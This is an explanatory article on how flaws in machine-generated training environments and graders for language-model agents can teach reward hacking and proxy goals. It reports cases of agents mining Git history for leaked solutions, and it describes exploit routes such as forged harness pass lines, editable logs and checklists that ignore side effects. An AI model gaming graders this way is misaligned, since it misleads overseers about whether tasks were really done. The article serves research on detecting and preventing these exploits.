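# Proxy goals in automatically generated environment suites for language-model agents

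## Generated environments, graders and proxy goals

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files, query databases or click through a website as well as write text. Developers train such agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This training requires many practice tasks, each with a small simulated environment where the agent's mistakes don't affect real files.

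Building those worlds by hand is slow. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts three of them in τ²-bench, a standard hand-built test for customer-service agents. Since 2025, developers have increasingly had language models write the worlds instead, hundreds or thousands at a time, often including the part that decides whether an attempt succeeded. An agent trained in these worlds learns what the tasks reward, which may differ from what its designers intended. If one model wrote all the tasks, it may have made the same mistake in many of them, though the variety of tasks may also make such mistakes cancel out.

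### One coding task in detail

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, built coding tasks from pull requests (changes that programmers proposed to a project) and the issues (bug reports or requests) behind them. These came from GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source software. One issue they show is a request for a program to check a full commit hash, the long string of characters that the version-control system Git uses to identify a saved change.

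An *environment* is a task of this kind together with everything needed to attempt and score it. It has instructions (here the text of the issue), a starting state (the project's files before the change, inside an isolated container), tools (commands for reading files, editing them and running programs) and a *grader*, which turns an attempt into a reward. Here the grader is a script that runs selected tests on the agent's edited code and passes the attempt if the tests pass. In other environments it is a program that inspects a database, or a language model that reads a transcript of the attempt. Many papers call the grader a verifier.

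This grader's tests accept code that checks only the first seven characters of the hash, although the issue requires a check of the full hash. An agent that writes such code is rewarded without having done the task, which is a *false positive*. Any way of earning reward without doing the intended task is an *exploit*. Before admitting a grader, Fu and colleagues run it on the old code, where the tests must fail, and on the code with the original programmer's patch, where the tests must pass. Another agent then checks the logs for cheats such as a hard-coded exit code. A grader with the seven-character flaw can pass all these checks because neither run includes a wrong solution that looks nearly right.

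An *environment suite* is the collection of environments that developers use to train one agent. The daVinci-Env suite contains 45,320 environments, drawn from about 12,800 code repositories. The *harness* is the shared software that runs the agent, its tools and the grader in every environment. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the entire software layer around a model, including its memory and permission limits. In daVinci-Env, every grading script must print a fixed label followed by an exit code, and the harness reads pass or fail from that line. As a hypothetical example, if an agent's own code could print that line, the agent could use the same method to fake a pass in all 45,320 environments.

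In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) formalize the same idea as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes and a function that assigns rewards. "Partially observable" means that the agent chooses its actions based on its past observations rather than the full state.

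### How graded attempts change an agent

Reinforcement learning is the general name for training of this sort. An agent's *policy* is the probability it gives to each possible action after a given history, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to reward. A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at one task with each other. Wang and colleagues used 16 attempts per task. Each attempt receives an "advantage",

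A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where R is the attempt's own reward. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Say that rewards are 1 or 0 and that 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches the agent nothing.

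The formula does not account for how an attempt earned its reward. If fifteen honest attempts fail on a harder task and one attempt finds an exploit by chance, the mean reward drops to 1/16 and the exploit's advantage is about +3.9, more than twice that of an honest success in the easier case. Some versions of the method reduce this difference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean, which gives the lone exploit an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the honest success. In both versions, training strongly reinforces a false positive on a task that the agent cannot yet solve.

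### How a pipeline writes an environment

The *generator* is the language model, program or pipeline that writes or assembles environments. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a generator that produces systems like those a shop or office uses, with stored orders, messages or files that an agent looks up and changes through tools.

The pipeline begins by choosing domains. A language model reads two existing collections of tasks, keeps those that imply a particular system with its own data, and writes a description of each system. Software drops the near-duplicates. A model then plans the data each system must keep, the rules it must obey and the tools it should offer, and writes the code piece by piece. The pipeline combines the pieces into a single Python file and discards any file that does not parse.

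The pipeline then filters the systems by testing their tools. One model, which cannot see the code, makes tool calls, some of them deliberately faulty, such as a request to delete a file that does not exist. A second model reads the tool's source code, its output and the resulting change in the stored data, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 rounds, the pipeline discards any system with a pass rate below 0.85. This left 191 systems, with an average of 18.6 tools each.

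The pipeline then writes the tasks. A model first fills the system with starting data, then composes a challenging task from it. The data has to come first because an agent cannot, for example, cancel an order that is not in the database. Finally, a model breaks the task into a checklist and writes a grader for each item, a short function that checks the system's final state and returns true or false. The reward is the fraction of functions that return true. Song and colleagues produced about 7,000 tasks this way.

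The two-model filter finishes before any grader exists, so it tests the tools but not the graders. As evidence for the graders, Song and colleagues note that stronger models succeed more often under them. This is reassuring but indirect, because it would also hold if a few hundred of the 7,000 had loopholes. A checklist also covers only what its author listed. If the task is to cancel one order and the checklist covers only whether that order was cancelled, an agent that cancels every order in the shop could get full marks. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) guard against this in their web environments by comparing the database before and after, row by row, and asking a language model whether the intended change happened and nothing else did.

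Wang and colleagues first write ten tasks per scenario, then build the database and tools those tasks require. A program compares the database before and after each attempt, and a language model gives the final verdict based on that comparison and the transcript. GPT-5 both wrote the environments and served as the judge. In *Agent-World* (2026), one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, likewise explored the environments, wrote the tasks and produced the grading code. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent clone real websites. A typical task is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and a checking program looks up the right answer in the clone's own database. In a small sample, human annotators found the graders correct 76% of the time.

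In all of these, the model writes code that then runs without it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, contrast this with a second design, in which a language model simulates the environment and generates a response to each action as it happens. *SynthTools* (2025) uses this design to simulate tools. This approach scales easily, but the simulated worlds can contradict themselves from one step to the next.

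### Where environments come from, and how many there are

A language model can write an environment from very little input. Agent World Model, for example, started from 100 popular domain names. Scripts can instead assemble environments from things people have already made. In daVinci-Env, Fu and colleagues take the code, the issue and the reference fix from GitHub, but language models write the container set-up and the grading script, and sometimes add tests. The two methods therefore overlap, and a suite of "real" tasks may still have graders written by a language model.

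An automatic curriculum selects or edits environments according to how well the agent is doing. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that produces endless problems of one type, such as sorting an array or solving a Sudoku, at an adjustable difficulty. Once a model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the current top level, the top level goes up by one. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) combines a curriculum with a generator to write new environments that are meant to be at the limit of the agent's current ability.

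Commercial developers also use generated environments. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI stated in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that it had generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Its September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes post-training as standard, with no new algorithm and all the substantive changes in the data pipeline, including automated construction of environments. *IQuest-Q1* (October 2026) describes judging agents that look for leaked answers and for mismatches between instructions, reference solutions and graders, and repair the defective cases. Outsiders have little evidence for checking such accounts. Wang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-AI released neither the environments behind V3.2 nor the pipeline that made them.

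| Suite | Date | Stated size | Used to train agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE-Gym (Zeng and colleagues) | Nov 2025 | 400 hand-built problem generators | all 400, by reinforcement learning |
| *SynthTools* | Nov 2025 | 6,800 sets of tools, 79,925 tasks | released as a dataset |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Dec 2025 | over 1,800 environments, 85,000 prompts | reinforcement learning |
| EnvScaler (Song and colleagues) | Jan 2026 | 191 systems, about 7,000 tasks | 140 systems by imitation, 51 by reinforcement learning |
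| Agent World Model (Wang and colleagues) | Feb 2026 | 1,000 systems, 10,000 tasks | 526 systems and 3,315 tasks, by reinforcement learning |
| daVinci-Env (Fu and colleagues) | Mar 2026 | 45,320 coding tasks | about 9,000, by imitation |
| VeriEnv (Chae and colleagues) | Mar 2026 | 149 cloned websites, 7,400 tasks | 97 websites, by imitation |

"Imitation" here means that the agent learned to copy successful attempts, which a stronger model often produced. A flawed grader can still harm this training by letting bad attempts into the examples.

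The papers do not all measure size in the same unit, and most count a whole simulated system as one environment. Under the definition given earlier, an environment has one task and one grader, so Agent World Model offers 10,000 environments that share 1,000 databases. The distinction matters because a bug in one system's tools carries over to every task built on that system.

Low costs partly explain the growth. Agent World Model's pipeline cost about $57 per hundred systems, and cloning a website cost $3.60 on average. daVinci-Env was more expensive, at $891,000 in total, or roughly $20 per environment. The other reason is that training on a variety of environments helps agents perform. Wang and colleagues found that an agent became much worse on outside benchmarks after training on 10 of their systems, improved substantially with 100 and improved again with 526. Zeng and colleagues likewise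 saw better results on unfamiliar problem types as they added training environments. Both studies measured success on new tasks, but not what the agent was aiming at when it succeeded.

The same goes for measurements of variety. Wang and colleagues checked their systems for repetition by comparing scenario descriptions, database designs and tool lists, but not graders. They found that variety held up as the collection grew.

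### Two routes to a proxy goal

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to accomplish. A *proxy goal* is a different aim that earns similar reward in training but leads to different behavior when pursuing it no longer achieves the intended goal. Agents can acquire a proxy goal in two different ways.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward through exploits. It happens when the grader rewards the wrong thing, as the seven-character hash check does. An agent that has encountered many similarly flawed tests could learn to aim at passing the tests, and do what the issue asks only as far as the tests require.

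*Goal misgeneralization* is competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, and it can happen even if every reward in training was correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it was accompanied by an expert that always took the right order, so following the expert earned reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent competently followed the anti-expert, even as its rewards turned negative. The grader was correct throughout, but in training, visiting the spheres in order and following the other player required the same moves. An environment in which the two goals lead to different behaviour is a *distinguishing environment*, and this agent first encountered one after training.

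A little notation shows how both routes run through the suite as a whole. Let Rᵢ(π) be the reward that policy π can expect in environment i. Training on n environments pushes up the average

(1/n) · [R₁(π) + R₂(π) + … + Rₙ(π)].

If a policy that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues a proxy receive the same reward in all n environments, their average rewards are equal, and something other than average reward determines which one the agent acquires. If a faulty grader gives the proxy policy more reward, the average favours the proxy. An *idiosyncratic flaw* occurs in one environment or very few, so it changes only one or a few terms of the sum. A *shared flaw* recurs across many environments because they have a common origin, so it moves many terms in the same direction.

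A flaw shared across a suite can produce a proxy goal through either the graders or the choice of tasks. If the graders share the flaw, as they would if every checklist omitted side effects, the same exploit works repeatedly and the result is reward hacking. If the flaw is in the choice of tasks, every reward can be correct and still fit two different goals equally well. Shah and colleagues give a small example using the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked algebra problems, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. Given a problem with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?". Each example was correct, but all ten involved asking about unknowns.

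Agent World Model offers a hint of the same thing in a generated suite. Its tasks leave out situations in which the agent should refuse, and its reward for correctly formatted tool calls penalizes refusals, so both favor acting over refusing. After training, the mid-sized agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on a benchmark category that tests resistance to hallucination, and Wang and colleagues name the formatting reward as the likely cause. The evidence is weak because the smallest agent's score barely changed, the largest agent's rose slightly, and a benchmark score is a poor guide to an agent's goals.

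No published experiment seems to have varied the diversity of a generated suite and measured which goal the agent learned. The evidence comes from audits of existing suites and experiments on related problems, and it bears on two questions. The first is whether flaws that reward the same unintended goal recur across a suite's environments, or whether the defects are mostly unrelated. The second is whether making a suite more varied leaves the agent less likely to learn the proxy goal. It could, because more environments would distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. But variety could also remove every other regularity, so that exploiting a weakness shared by the graders is the only behaviour that always earns reward.

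## What it means for flaws to be correlated, and where the correlation comes from

The flaws in an environment suite can be correlated in three senses, and a suite can have one kind of correlation without the others.

*Recurrence* means that the same flaw appears in many environments. If half the graders in a set of simulated shops overlook needless cancellations, the same exploit works in half the shops. In ordinary software too, a single root cause can produce the same bug in many parts of a program, or even in different programs. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes 80 recurring patterns, with 850 corresponding fixes, in a collection of more than 1,900 security bugs.

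*Dependence* means that finding a flaw in one environment raises the probability of a flaw in another. The two flaws can be different. For example, a carelessly built database might give one task a wrong reference answer and let another task pass before the agent has done anything. Flaws can also recur without being dependent. If a model makes the same mistake at random in one out of ten graders, the flaw recurs throughout the suite, but for someone who already knows that rate, finding the mistake in one grader doesn't change the probability that the next grader has it.

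*A common strategy* means that different flaws reward the same general approach. One grader might compare only the first seven characters of a hash, another might check that a file exists but not what is in it, and a third might read a log that the agent can edit. No single trick works on all three, but an agent could earn reward from each by working out what the grader checks and supplying exactly that.

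### An invented suite of 1,000 environments

Correlation between flaws affects how much reward an agent can gain by learning a single trick. Suppose 200 of a suite's 1,000 environments have a flawed grader, rewards are 0 or 1, and the agent would otherwise fail those 200 environments. If each flaw is different, any one trick works in only one environment and raises the agent's average reward across the suite by 0.001. If all 200 share one flaw, one trick works in all of them and raises the average by 0.2.

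The strategy "find out what the grader checks and satisfy that" can exploit flaws in 20% of the suite, whether the 200 flawed environments share one flaw or each have a different one, but it takes effort to search for them. An agent can find a shared flaw once and reuse it. If the flaws differ, it has to search again in each environment, and some searches will fail. If half of them fail, the strategy still works in 10% of the suite, a hundred times as many environments as any single trick. In the 800 sound environments, satisfying the grader means doing the task, so the strategy's only drawback there is the effort of searching. An agent that used this strategy everywhere would be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behavior according to what it believes the grader rewards.

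How much effort a search takes depends on what the agent can see. It takes little if the tests are in a folder the agent can read, and a lot if they run somewhere else and return only a pass or a fail after the attempt is over. Two suites with the same 200 flaws could therefore reward the general strategy very differently.

Flaws can also be statistically dependent. Suppose the 1,000 environments use 50 simulated systems, with 20 tasks each, and ten of the systems have broken data that spoils every grader built on them. The suite again has 200 flawed environments. An environment chosen at random has a 20% chance of being flawed, but if it is, the other 19 on the same system are too. If each broken system allows a different trick, the best single trick works in 20 environments, or 2% of the suite.

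### How many independent environments a suite is worth

Survey statisticians face a similar problem. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so 1,000 people from 50 large households tell a pollster less than 1,000 people from separate homes. The standard correction, which statisticians derive from the "design effect", is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

where N is the number of environments and r is the average correlation between two of them. Here the correlated quantity is whether an environment has a given flaw, which is 1 or 0.

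The formula comes from setting two variances equal. If each environment has variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the average over the suite has variance (σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)r). An average over N_eff independent environments has variance σ²/N_eff.

With N = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the denominator is about 51, so the suite is equivalent to about 20 independent environments. Enlarging the suite to 10,000 environments barely changes this, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is 20. In the example with 50 systems, each environment is perfectly correlated with 19 others and, if the systems break independently, uncorrelated with the remaining 980. The average correlation is therefore 19/999, and the formula gives exactly 50, the number of systems.

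N_eff measures how well a large suite averages flaws out, not how large the incentive is. Suppose a pipeline produces flawed environments 20% of the time in the long run. If the flaws are independent, the proportion in a suite of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If r = 0.05, it is about 9 points, so one suite might have 10% flawed environments and another 30%. The expected proportion is 20% in both cases, and a high N_eff only makes a suite's actual proportion more likely to be close to that.

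False positives also don't average out to zero in a larger suite, because each one adds reward. Averaging can cancel errors that point in opposite directions, such as when some graders favor excessive caution and others favor haste, but 200 errors that all favor an agent that looks for the grader's weak point will not cancel.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, applied the same formula on a smaller scale, to the tests inside one grader. They collected 1,840 problems from programming competitions, with an average of about 37 wrong submissions per problem, and measured how often growing sets of machine-made tests caught the wrong programs. Detection rose quickly and then levelled off below 100%, because new tests tended to catch the same mistakes as the old ones. Ma and colleagues derive an approximate ceiling of

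1 − (1 − p)^(1/r),

where p is the chance that a single test catches the error and r is the correlation between tests. If p were 0.1 and r were 0.05, the ceiling would be about 88%, so even an endless supply of such tests would let 12% of wrong programs through. The measured curves fit this account, though a levelling curve could also arise if random tests simply never reach certain errors.

### How repetitive is a single generator?

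When one language model writes a whole suite, its habits are an obvious source of correlation between flaws. Most of the evidence on such habits concerns prose. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

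In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs from the whole pool of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this comparison. The random pairs answer different requests, so any two on-topic answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. They built a stricter baseline by pairing original answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent repetition therefore arises because the answers respond to the same request.

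Some of the effect remains, because Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest formed a long tail of rarer comparisons, not the two clusters that Jiang and colleagues had described. Neither team had a human baseline, which matters because people have also compared time to a river for millennia.

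Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They had 23 models answer each of 390 requests 50 times. The requests were in 13 languages, and about three people had already answered each one. Two answers from the same model had an average embedding similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two different models and 0.657 for two people. The difference in similarity also appeared when they measured overlapping strings of characters instead of embeddings. Three people per request is a small baseline, and comparing one model with several people is uneven. But that comparison is the relevant one for environment suites, because the alternative to one generator writing every task is usually many people writing them.

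Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, had a model write Python exercises, each with a description, tests and a solution. They asked for 50 exercises on each of 20 combinations of a theme and a programming concept, such as cooking and loops. They computed an effective number of distinct exercises from the similarities between embeddings. By this measure, 50 exercises from a plain prompt amounted to about 8 distinct usable ones. A prompt that first made the model brainstorm unusual ideas raised this to about 12. Experts who sorted exercises by hand found about 16 groups with the brainstorming prompt, and about 9 with a prompt that only told the model to think step by step. Part of the repetition came from the request, since all 50 exercises had to share a theme and concept.

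Exercises with similar text do not necessarily have similar bugs. Two nearly identical cooking exercises could have one sound set of tests and one faulty set. A simulated shop and a simulated hospital might have no words in common and still have graders that both ignore side effects. The count of 8 distinct exercises is therefore not an estimate of N_eff for flaws, and a suite that scores high for variety could still have one flaw throughout. Wang and colleagues left the graders out when they measured variety in Agent World Model, so their measurements cannot rule this out.

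### Repeated errors in generated programs

Studies of faulty code give more direct evidence. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications such as online shops, blogs and internal office tools. They used two scanners to look for insecure patterns in the source code, then measured how often a model's flaws recurred in other programs it wrote.

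| What changed between the programs | Recurrence score, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| The program, with the same feature in each | 31% to 51% |
| The wording of the same request | 12% to 36% |
| The program, within one field of use | 28% to 46% |
| The field of use | 42% to 59% |

For some features, the repetition was almost complete. Account registration, for example, had a recurrence score of 100% in four of the six models. For every model, flaws also carried over between fields of use at a higher rate than they recurred within one field. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many of the flaws are coding habits of the model rather than products of a particular kind of application. The comparison may overstate the support for this conclusion, since a flaw profile drawn from several other fields can rest on more programs than one drawn from a single field. The scanners also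 make mistakes. A manual check confirmed 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's.

These are security holes rather than faulty graders. But a generated shop with accounts, orders and stored messages is much the same kind of program as the environments that EnvScaler and similar pipelines produce, so the same habits probably persist when a model writes environments.

Engineers have long worried about correlated errors in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote on each output. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether LLM-generated programs do, using twelve models, 224 problems, five programming languages and three prompt styles.

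If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests should share 0.8. Nogueira and colleagues found that 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this baseline. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

Failures overlapped most among programs from the same model, while changing the style of prompt made almost no difference. A majority vote among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty code and often found the same underlying mistake in programs that failed different tests, so counting shared failures can understate how often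 programs share a mistake.

The baseline assumes that all tests are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, failures overlap more than the baseline predicts, even if neither program's failures influence the other's. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs, all among the hardest 2%, where each has an independent 50% chance of failing. Both then fail on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times the 0.01% that the baseline predicts. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analyzing edge cases separately, but they do not remove it. In a suite, varying difficulty is itself a source of correlated flaws. If graders for concurrent programs are difficult to write, many of the graders for those programs will be wrong.

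### Errors that come from the specification

People make correlated errors too. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defense program without communicating, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with language models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined 23 models with five coding tools and three programming languages, kept the 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests, and ran each on a million random inputs.

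At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faults involved two of the 15 conditions that each program had to check. These conditions call for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

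Ron and colleagues' results also show that programs that look very different can share the same flaws. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures they could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A Pascal program and a Rust program can contain the same geometrical error.

Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. This pattern makes sense if voting removes mistakes that only one program makes and leaves about 419 failures that many programs share. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program from each combination of model, tool and language.

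The human result suggests that language models are not the only source of correlated flaws. Ron and colleagues recount that Eckhardt and Lee had already argued on theoretical grounds that programmers working separately from the same imperfect specification will misread it in similar ways. Replacing one generator with twenty human authors might not make a suite's flaws independent if they all follow the same instructions for writing graders.

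### Would several generators help?

A developer could instead use several models to write a suite, but the benefit depends on how different their mistakes are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. For 349 models answering questions with more options, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities.

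*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option even more often, 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Random choice is a lenient baseline for these numbers because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating for each question how often two wrong answers coincide among the remaining models. A question with one very tempting answer therefore does not count as evidence of a special link between two models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) likewise compares agreement with a baseline that preserves each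 model's own distribution of wrong answers. Its results suggest that models from OpenAI and Anthropic share some confident errors, but the comparison covered only 46 questions, and at least one test was not statistically significant.

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, also saw overlap in code. They gave three assistants identical requests for office scripts, and 9 of the 17 kinds of weakness they recorded appeared in code from all three. This evidence is thin because there were only nine scripts, and a fourth model reviewed them with a limit of five findings per script. It reached that limit on every script, for 45 findings in total, so some of the overlap may reflect what that reviewer usually reports.

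Kim and colleagues' result about accurate models seems to conflict with that of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. One possible explanation is that the multiple-choice questions that strong models still get wrong include some that are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, and good models would agree on those. Writing a grader is more like writing code than like answering a quiz, so Nogueira and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. Their result gives some support to mixing generators, provided that the developer chooses them well. On a scale where zero means chance overlap, pairs of models scored from 0.80 to 2.40, so even the least correlated pair was well short of independence.

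### Tests with the same blind spots as the code

In a generated suite, the model that writes the task often writes the tests too. Ma and colleagues had three open models write 50 tests for each competition problem. The tests often detected fewer than 60% of wrong programs, and they caught every known wrong submission in fewer than 10% of problems. On problems with official tests, model-written solutions did substantially better on the models' own tests than on the official ones.

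Ma and colleagues also took model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a well-known coding benchmark that uses a model to produce test inputs, and submitted them to the competition site LeetCode. The site found errors that the benchmark had missed in about 20% of cases for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. They use the term "homogenization trap" for the tendency of model-written tests to concentrate on the mistakes that models typically make and miss the more varied mistakes that people make. They support this with a two-dimensional plot of error patterns, in which the models' errors form a tight cluster and the human errors spread out. The plot alone is weak evidence, since Schaeffer and colleagues showed for the metaphors that a two-dimensional plot can make data look more clustered than it is. The comparisons with official tests and with LeetCode are stronger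 evidence.

The agent in training is often a language model with habits similar to the generator's, so both may overlook the same cases. If the agent's code doesn't handle an empty list and the generator's tests don't check for one, the agent gets a false positive without looking for one, and training reinforces the mistake.

Human input helped, though sometimes only slightly. With hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, the tests caught every wrong submission on 15.1% of problems from one competition site, up from 11.3%. Ma and colleagues' full method, which also gives the model incorrect human submissions to analyze, reached 32.6% on their benchmark.

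### Templates, build scripts and the harness

A *prompt template* is a fixed set of instructions with blanks for details such as the theme of a task. Nguyen and colleagues used a single template for 1,000 exercises. It required each solution to pass its tests, but did not require any wrong program to fail them. This omission removed the same safeguard from all 1,000 sets of tests, though it did not by itself make any particular set weak.

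Varying the template would fix an omission only if the new versions included the missing instruction. Rewording alone seems to do little about a model's habits. Some of the flaws that Kordonsky and colleagues recorded persisted after paraphrasing, and prompt style had almost no effect on shared failures in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling or original metaphors made the embeddings of the answers more varied, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

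A *build script*, the code that assembles an environment's files and software, can repeat the same error in every environment it builds, such as leaving the reference solution where the agent can read it. A flaw in a shared simulated system can also repeat, but across fewer tasks. EnvScaler has about 7,000 tasks on 191 systems, or roughly 37 per system. If a broken system spoiled all of its tasks, and systems broke independently, the suite would average out that kind of flaw about as well as 191 independent environments.

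The harness is the extreme case, because every environment uses it. If the harness has a flaw, such as a forgeable pass line, the correlation is 1 and N_eff is 1, no matter how varied the tasks are.

Shared flaws are, however, easier for the developer to repair. In the invented suite with 200 flawed environments, a careful inspection of 20 environments chosen at random has about a 99% chance of including at least one flawed grader, whether or not the flaws are related. Fixing one flaw repairs all 200 environments if they share it, but only one environment if the flaws are all different.

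### Filters can leave the shared flaws behind

Developers usually filter a suite before training on it, often with another language model. If the filter makes the same mistakes as the generator, it will approve the generator's typical errors and reject the unusual ones. Kim and colleagues observed the same basic problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. This risk also applies to the graders used in training. In Agent World Model, for example, GPT-5 both wrote the environments and judged the attempts.

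In another invented example, such a filter screens a suite of 1,000 environments. Of these, 100 each have a unique flaw, and another 100 share one flaw that the filter's model tends to miss. The filter discards 90 of the environments with unique flaws but only 10 of those with the shared flaw. This leaves 900 environments, of which 100 are flawed, so the proportion of flawed environments falls from 20% to 11%. But 90 of those 100 have the shared flaw, so the trick that exploits it still works in 10% of the suite.

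A filter can also create a shared weakness by removing good tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) examines tests from AceCoder, a pipeline in which a language model writes each test's input and expected output together, with no reference program to compute the answer. The model is less likely to get the output wrong when the input is short, so when the pipeline discards tests that appear incorrect, it removes more of the long ones. For one competition problem, the 16 surviving tests used sizes no larger than 5, so a program far too slow for the real problem would pass them all. Another method produced inputs as large as 100,000 for the same problem.

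## What audits of environment suites have found

### Reference solutions left in the workspace

In coding environments built from real repositories, the agent's workspace may already contain the solution. Gui (2026) explains how this happens in *Coding or Cheating?*. A script usually copies a whole project, including its history, and then resets the files to their state before a programmer fixed the issue. Git still keeps the later versions in its internal storage until a cleanup removes them, and by default the cleanup keeps recent ones. Unless the developer takes further steps, the fix remains in the agent's copy of the project.

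Every environment the script builds can have the same leak, so one exploit could work in projects as different as a compiler, a video encoder and an operating system.

Gui measured how often models look for leaked answers, not how often environments contain them. The experiment used 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with the later history removed and the network blocked. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some searched the project's history, some Git's internal storage, and some the rest of the disk. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but Gui did not examine their training. Some behavior that Gui counted as cheating, such as listing installed packages, can also be part of honest work.

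In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found such leaks in a training suite and measured how often agents used them. They trained models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. Some of the tasks came from CodeWorld, a pipeline that produced 3,104 usable environments in which the agent adds a feature to an existing project. In one early run, agents exploited a leaked solution in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned reward.

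Together, these figures imply that at most about 29% of the attempts earned any reward. The tasks were hard. In screening, a model failed all eight tries on 2,566 of the 3,104 tasks. When honest successes are this rare, an exploit that agents use only occasionally can account for much of the reward.

The solutions had leaked in several places, including Git history, build folders, second copies of the source code and software caches. All these leaks arose because the environments were made by hiding part of a finished project, but checking any one place would have missed the leaks in the others. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. They report the share of attempts that used a leak, not the share of environments that had one, so a few leaky environments could account for a large share of those attempts.

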